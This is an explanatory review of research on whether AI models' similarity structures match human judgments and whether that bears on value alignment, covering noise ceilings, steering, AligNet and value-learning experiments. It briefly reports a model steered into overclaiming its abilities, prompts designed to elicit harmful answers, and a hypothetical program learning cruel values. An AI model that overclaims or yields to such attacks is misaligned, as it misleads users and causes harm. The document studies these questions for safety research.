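Distances can differ even without superposition. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, consider four neurons that respond to directions on a circle, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. If the preferred directions are north, east, south and west, each of these activates a different neuron, so their representations don't overlap. If all four preferences turn by 45 degrees, north activates two neurons equally and shares one of them with east. The similarity between north and east then rises from 0 to 0.5, on a scale where north's similarity to itself is 1. The exact direction can still be worked out equally well from either set of neurons.

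A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks human-like features. This is another reason to be cautious about choosing between interpretability methods by how closely they match people, as in the comparison of ExpertLens with sparse autoencoders.

### What a model uses

Investigators may be able to read information from a model's activations that the model never uses. For example, long words often enter a language model in several pieces, so its activations may reveal a word's length even if nothing later in the model depends on that length. A similarity score also can't show whether the model uses the information, because it compares patterns of activity without testing their effects.

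To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and observe the model's behaviour. In the pixel experiments, removing the pixel ruined the pixel networks' answers, so they were using it, but made no difference to the ordinary network. Iaia and colleagues changed only the embeddings in their similarity analysis and didn't run the models with the altered embeddings. Their result shows that the match with people depends partly on concreteness, but not that BERT uses concreteness to predict words.

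Steering provides some of the missing evidence. In the earlier finding, activating a concept's expert neurons made a model write about the concept, so these neurons can affect its output. This doesn't show that the model normally relies on them, because forcing a neuron far above its usual activity may have effects that it never has otherwise. Switching neurons off tests reliance more directly, although the model may still write about the concept if other neurons carry the same information.

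Successful steering is also weak evidence that a model's distances between concepts are human-like. In experiments with Gemma 2, some steering methods made the model as accurate as people at judging size or kind, but its representation of how the objects relate to each other still differed from the human one.

A stronger test would intervene on the overlap that ExpertLens measures. In the earlier imaginary example, "dog" had 100 experts, which included 60 of the 80 experts on "cat" but only 10 of the 90 on "car". Switching off the dog experts would disable 75 per cent of the cat experts and 11 per cent of the car experts. If the model uses these neurons to process the concepts, it should get much worse at predicting text about cats and only slightly worse at predicting text about cars. Switching off 100 random neurons would show how much damage to expect from losing any 100 neurons.

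If the damage followed people's similarity judgments across many pairs, the human-like pattern would be part of how the model works, not just something an investigator can measure. But the damage could also result from words appearing in the same texts, as "cat" and "dog" do. The test would need pairs like "clothes" and "closet", which people associate but don't consider alike.

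## Does matching human similarity bear on value alignment?

A model could use its concepts for purposes that people would reject even if its distances between concepts match people's, it derives those distances from the same features, and it uses the concepts when it processes text. There is some evidence, though, that human-like representations make it easier for a system to learn what people want.

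### From a score to a claim about values

Some projects treat similarity to people as evidence of safety. The Foresight Institute's profile *Ninon Lizé Masclef* describes a 2026 project to "verify AI safety" by measuring the "cognitive distance" between AI systems and human imagination. The project uses a model that decodes brain activity as its reference. To draw a conclusion about safety from a score at the noise ceiling, researchers would have to establish five claims, each with its own evidence.

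| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model's score is at the ceiling | A correct ceiling for the same human data, and a confidence interval that rules out a large gap |
| The model and people share a similarity structure | The same result with new people and new items, including items on which rival models disagree |
| They share concepts | Tests that separate features that usually occur together, such as size and loudness |
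| The model uses the concepts in its decisions | Interventions that change a concept's representation and then change the decisions that depend on it |
| The model pursues what people value | The choices it makes, especially when a harmful option would serve its other goals better |

Similarity judgments can't support the claim about values, however precise they are, because they don't record which of two things is better. For example, a dissimilarity matrix records only that helping someone is very different from harming them.

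### One concept of harm, two uses

Suppose a program estimates how much a message would hurt its recipient, and both its estimates and its distances between messages match people's. A social network could use the program to block the most hurtful messages, and a harasser could use it to choose which ones to send. Both would have the same representation of harm and the same score against the noise ceiling, and would differ only in whether their rule for acting on the estimates favours low or high ones.

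Language models can switch between opposite behaviours in much the same way. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) studied 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts relevant to safety, including forms of honesty and deception. For each pair, they had language models write 1,000 stories about one concept and 1,000 matching stories about its opposite. They then ran the stories through another model and subtracted one set's average activations from the other's to get a concept direction.

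One pair contrasts honesty about one's limits with overclaiming. The researchers asked the model Qwen3-8B to persuade a user that it was better than similar systems, and pushed its activations along the direction that separates the two. The model offered to explain its capabilities and limitations when pushed toward honesty, and called itself "the ultimate genius" when pushed toward overclaiming. Finding this direction in a model shows that the model can represent the difference, but not which behavior it will tend toward.

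These directions can still be useful for safety. When Scherbakov and colleagues attacked models with prompts designed to get harmful answers, some safety-related directions shifted. Steering against the shifts suppressed the harmful answers without making the models refuse harmless requests more often. This requires a direction to track and affect a behaviour, whether or not its distances from other directions match human similarity judgments.

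### Training vision models to match people

Human-like representations might also help by leading a model to generalise as people expect. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) tests this with images, using a method called AligNet.

The researchers could have trained vision models directly on the millions of human odd-one-out choices about everyday objects. But those choices cover few images, and Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, explain that powerful models quickly overfit them and forget earlier skills. The team therefore worked in three steps:

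1. They took a model trained on images and captions, left its weights alone, and learned a linear adjustment to its representations that made its choices more like people's. This raised its accuracy on the human choices from 44.2 per cent to the 61.7 per cent mentioned earlier.
2. They used the adjusted model as a teacher to judge ten million triplets of photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. To make the triplets informative, they sorted the photographs into 500 clusters and drew two from one cluster and one from another.
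3. They trained other vision models to reproduce the probabilities the teacher gave to each choice, while keeping their weights close to the original ones.

Before this training, one model placed lizards near some plants and fruits that had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Afterwards it placed them near other animals.

To test the models, the team collected a new dataset, Levels, from 473 people. Some of its triplets show items from three different categories, some show three items from one category, and some show two items from one category and one from another. The table gives the models' accuracy before and after training.

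| Triplets | Human figure | Models before | Models after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| Three from one category | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% |

The paper calls the human figures noise ceilings, yet several models score above them, again because humans and models were scored against different targets. Five people judged each triplet. The researchers compared each person's answer with the majority answer of the other four, but they compared the models' answers with the majority answer of all five.

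The difference can be large. If people split 70, 20 and 10 per cent over the three options in every triplet, one person would match the majority of four others 62 per cent of the time (breaking ties at random), which is almost exactly the human figure for three different categories. But a model that always picked the most popular option would match the majority of five people 88 per cent of the time, so the AligNet models' 66 to 69 per cent would be well below the ceiling.

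Real triplets vary more than this. If agreement equalled the ceiling, the ceiling would be 62 per cent, and no model should beat it except by luck. All the AligNet models beat 62 per cent, so the true ceiling is probably higher, though these figures alone don't show by how much.

The table also shows that scores depend heavily on the items being compared. An ordinary image classifier reached 93.7 per cent on triplets with two categories before any training on human similarity. A smaller classifier of the same type scored 36.1 per cent on triplets with three categories, barely better than guessing. Classifiers learn to separate categories, so they can look human-like on a test of category boundaries without representing how the categories relate.

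Training models to match human similarity judgements also improved their performance on other tasks. When the models had to learn categories from one labelled image each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. One model's accuracy on pictures of pets rose 2.7-fold. The models also performed better when the test images came from different subgroups than the training images. On natural photographs that tend to fool neural networks, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

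After training, the models were also uncertain about more of the same things as people. For triplets from three different categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times was at most 0.18 before training and about 0.5 afterwards.

These gains matter for safety in a broad sense. A driving system that recognises unfamiliar obstacles is less likely to hit them, and one that is unsure when a person would be unsure can hand over control at sensible moments. Lampinen and Greff present the work as a step towards more trustworthy AI. But the tests measure how well models recognise and compare images, and none of them gives a model a reason to act against people's wishes. They also warn that human judgment is full of flaws and contradictions, so a perfect match may not always be desirable.

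### Models that match people poorly but learn well

Models can generalise well without matching people. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, studied how well vision models learn from a few examples and predicted that both the most and the least human-like models would do well.

Their argument imagines a teacher, Alice, who describes a new object to a student, Bob. She tells him whether it is closer to one familiar object or to another, and repeats this for many pairs. If Bob represents objects differently, some of her answers will be wrong in his terms. Let *ε* be the share that are wrong. By a standard result in information theory, each answer then gives Bob

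1 + *ε* log₂ *ε* + (1 − *ε*) log₂(1 − *ε*)

bits of useful information. When 10 per cent of the answers are wrong, this comes to 0.53 bits, so Bob needs about two answers for every bit. When 30 per cent are wrong, he needs more than eight, and when half are wrong, he learns nothing. But if 90 per cent are wrong and Bob knows it, he can reverse every answer and do as well as if only 10 per cent were wrong. Plotted against alignment, learning should therefore follow a U shape.

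Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. The most human-like models learned best from a few examples, but the least human-like ones beat those in the middle. The same pattern appeared on three sets of difficult images. The table gives the average accuracy of the five most human-like models, the five closest to average in human-likeness and the five least human-like.

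| Test images | Highest alignment | Average alignment | Lowest alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most networks | 60% | 10% | 31% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48% | 27% | 38% |

These differences are striking, but some of the models were better at recognising images in general. After the researchers controlled for accuracy on ordinary photographs, the correlations between alignment and accuracy on the difficult images were only 0.11 to 0.24. (They measured alignment here by its squared distance from the average, to allow for the U shape.)

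The theory fits the least human-like models less well than the U shape suggests. Among these models, it predicts an advantage only for those that disagree with people on more than half of the comparisons. A model with representations unrelated to people's would agree on about half, and should learn worst. One family of models, BEiT, had very low alignment but learned well from few examples. These models seem more likely to have had useful features of their own than human concepts in reverse.

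Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that alignment is "often a sufficient, but not necessary, condition" for learning from limited data and generalising well. "Sufficient" seems too strong, since alignment predicted only about 20 per cent of the variance in how well models learned from one example. The relation also weakened as the images in the task became less like the photographs used to measure alignment. It was weaker for small grey images of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits.

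### Learning what people approve of

The most direct evidence about values comes from Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They imagine a household robot whose owner penalizes it for stealing candy. The owner would want the robot to conclude that it shouldn't steal other things either, without having to try each theft first. Whether it does depends on which actions it treats as similar.

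The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office". People rated how moral each action was and how similar the actions were. The researchers also obtained a similarity matrix of the actions from each of 20 language models, and gave each matrix to a simple learning program. The program could learn which actions earned a reward, but it couldn't change the similarities.

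At each of 1,000 steps, the program chose one of ten actions and received that action's human rating, plus a little noise, as its reward. It learned from 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

When a language model's matrix matched the human one more closely, the program chose actions with higher ratings and took fewer that people had rated below 50 out of 100, both while learning and on the new actions. The results were similar when Wynn and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten kinds of rating, including honesty and fairness. In a control experiment where the reward was the number of characters in the description, the human matrix no longer gave the best results. So human-like similarities help with human values, but not with every task.

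In simulations, the researchers also corrupted a perfect similarity matrix by varying amounts. Below a certain level of agreement with the original, the program did worse than a standard method that didn't use similarities, so a program that generalises wrongly can be more harmful than one that treats every action as new.

Wynn and colleagues describe representational alignment as helpful but not sufficient for value alignment. Their set-up shows why, because the program gets its values from the ratings and only its way of generalising from the matrix. Suppose it has learned that stealing candy has a rating of 10 and returning a lost wallet a rating of 90, which are 40 points below and above the midpoint of 50. The two actions have a similarity of 0. A new action, stealing a bicycle, has a similarity of 0.8 to stealing candy and 0.1 to returning the wallet. In this simple case, the program's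 formula multiplies each known rating by the similarity and adds up the results:

0.8 × (−40) + 0.1 × 40 = −28.

The program therefore predicts a rating of 22 and avoids stealing the bicycle. If someone swaps the two ratings, the same similarities give +28, so the program predicts 78 and steals the bicycle. With human-like concepts, it would learn cruel values as quickly as kind ones.

The ratings also leave out much of what people value. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that representing values by a single number, as much research on value learning does, loses their hierarchical structure. Two actions might both get a rating of 50, one because it hardly matters and the other because it does great good and great harm. A program that learned only the number would treat them alike. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that morality is much more complex than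 a small set of ratings from English-speaking internet users in the United States.

### Does safety require human-like concepts?

Fedzechkina and colleagues claim early on that safe deployment of language models "requires such alignment" with human concepts, but the experiments don't support a claim that strong.

No experiment described here tests whether a model needs human-like concepts to be safe. The vision models that matched people poorly but learned well show only that some useful abilities don't depend on matching people. Sucholutsky and Griffiths point out that human representations may not help at all in fields such as protein folding and drug design. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins could use concepts that no person shares, and its users could still check the predictions in a laboratory.

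The claim is more plausible for a general assistant. Someone who tells it not to mislead customers can't list every misleading statement in advance, so the assistant has to decide which new cases resemble the ones the instruction was meant to cover. Wynn and colleagues' results suggest that human-like similarities would help it do this, if it is already trying to follow the instruction.

Even then, these studies don't show that the noise ceiling is a threshold for safety. In the experiments on values, performance tended to improve with alignment across the whole range of language models, so a model just below the ceiling would probably generalise about as well as one that reached it.

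### Consent, deception and other contested concepts

Most similarity tests use everyday nouns or pictures of objects. Safety often depends on concepts such as consent, deception, coercion and fairness, which are harder to picture and which people apply differently.

A high overall score reveals little about a few important concepts in a long list. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 word pairs involve such concepts, and that their ratings have the same average and spread as the rest. If a model correlates at 0.90 with people on the other 980 pairs and at zero on these 20, its overall correlation is about 0.98 × 0.90, or 0.88. If it gets the 20 pairs backwards, with a correlation of −0.90, the overall correlation is still about 0.86.

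A good score on everyday concepts may not carry over to contested ones such as deception. Alignment measured on photographs of objects predicted less about learning to recognise handwritten digits, and deception differs from those objects much more than digits do.

People's disagreements about consent may also be stable differences of opinion rather than noise, so a match with the average could hide a poor match with many individuals. This problem may have appeared in the experiments on values, where better alignment did not significantly help the program predict how difficult people would find new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty depends on each person's abilities, so the average rating doesn't reflect a widely shared view.

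None of the main studies discussed here provides a noise ceiling for similarity judgments about contested concepts. The human figures used with AligNet are for photographs, and those used with ExpertLens are for common words. Scherbakov and colleagues' directions cover deception, but the researchers used another language model to judge whether the directions picked out the right passages. Wynn and colleagues come closest because they collected human similarity judgments about morally relevant actions, but their main analysis compares language models with each other and doesn't include a ceiling.

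Measuring the model's side of the comparison would also require care. Scherbakov and colleagues note that the direction for a concept depends on the opposite chosen for it. Contrasting "honesty" with deception could give a different direction from contrasting it with tactful silence, and so different distances to every other concept.

The directions also need a lot of data. With eight stories on each side, they separated new stories fairly well, but two directions computed independently for the same concept had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories on each side, the cosine was above 0.9. A comparison based on eight stories per side could therefore seem not to match human similarity judgments just because the distances were unreliable.

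A suitable test would use short cases instead of single words. For example, one patient agrees to an operation after a full explanation, another patient's surgeon operates without asking, and a tenant freely agrees to an inspection. The two patients' cases share a topic, but the first patient and the tenant both gave consent. Researchers could ask people to judge the cases' similarity by consent alone and see whether the cases group the same way in a model's representation of consent.

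Researchers would need several people to judge each case twice, to distinguish people who change their own answers from people who consistently disagree with each other. To learn whether the model respects consent, they would have to put it in a situation where ignoring someone's refusal would help it finish a task.
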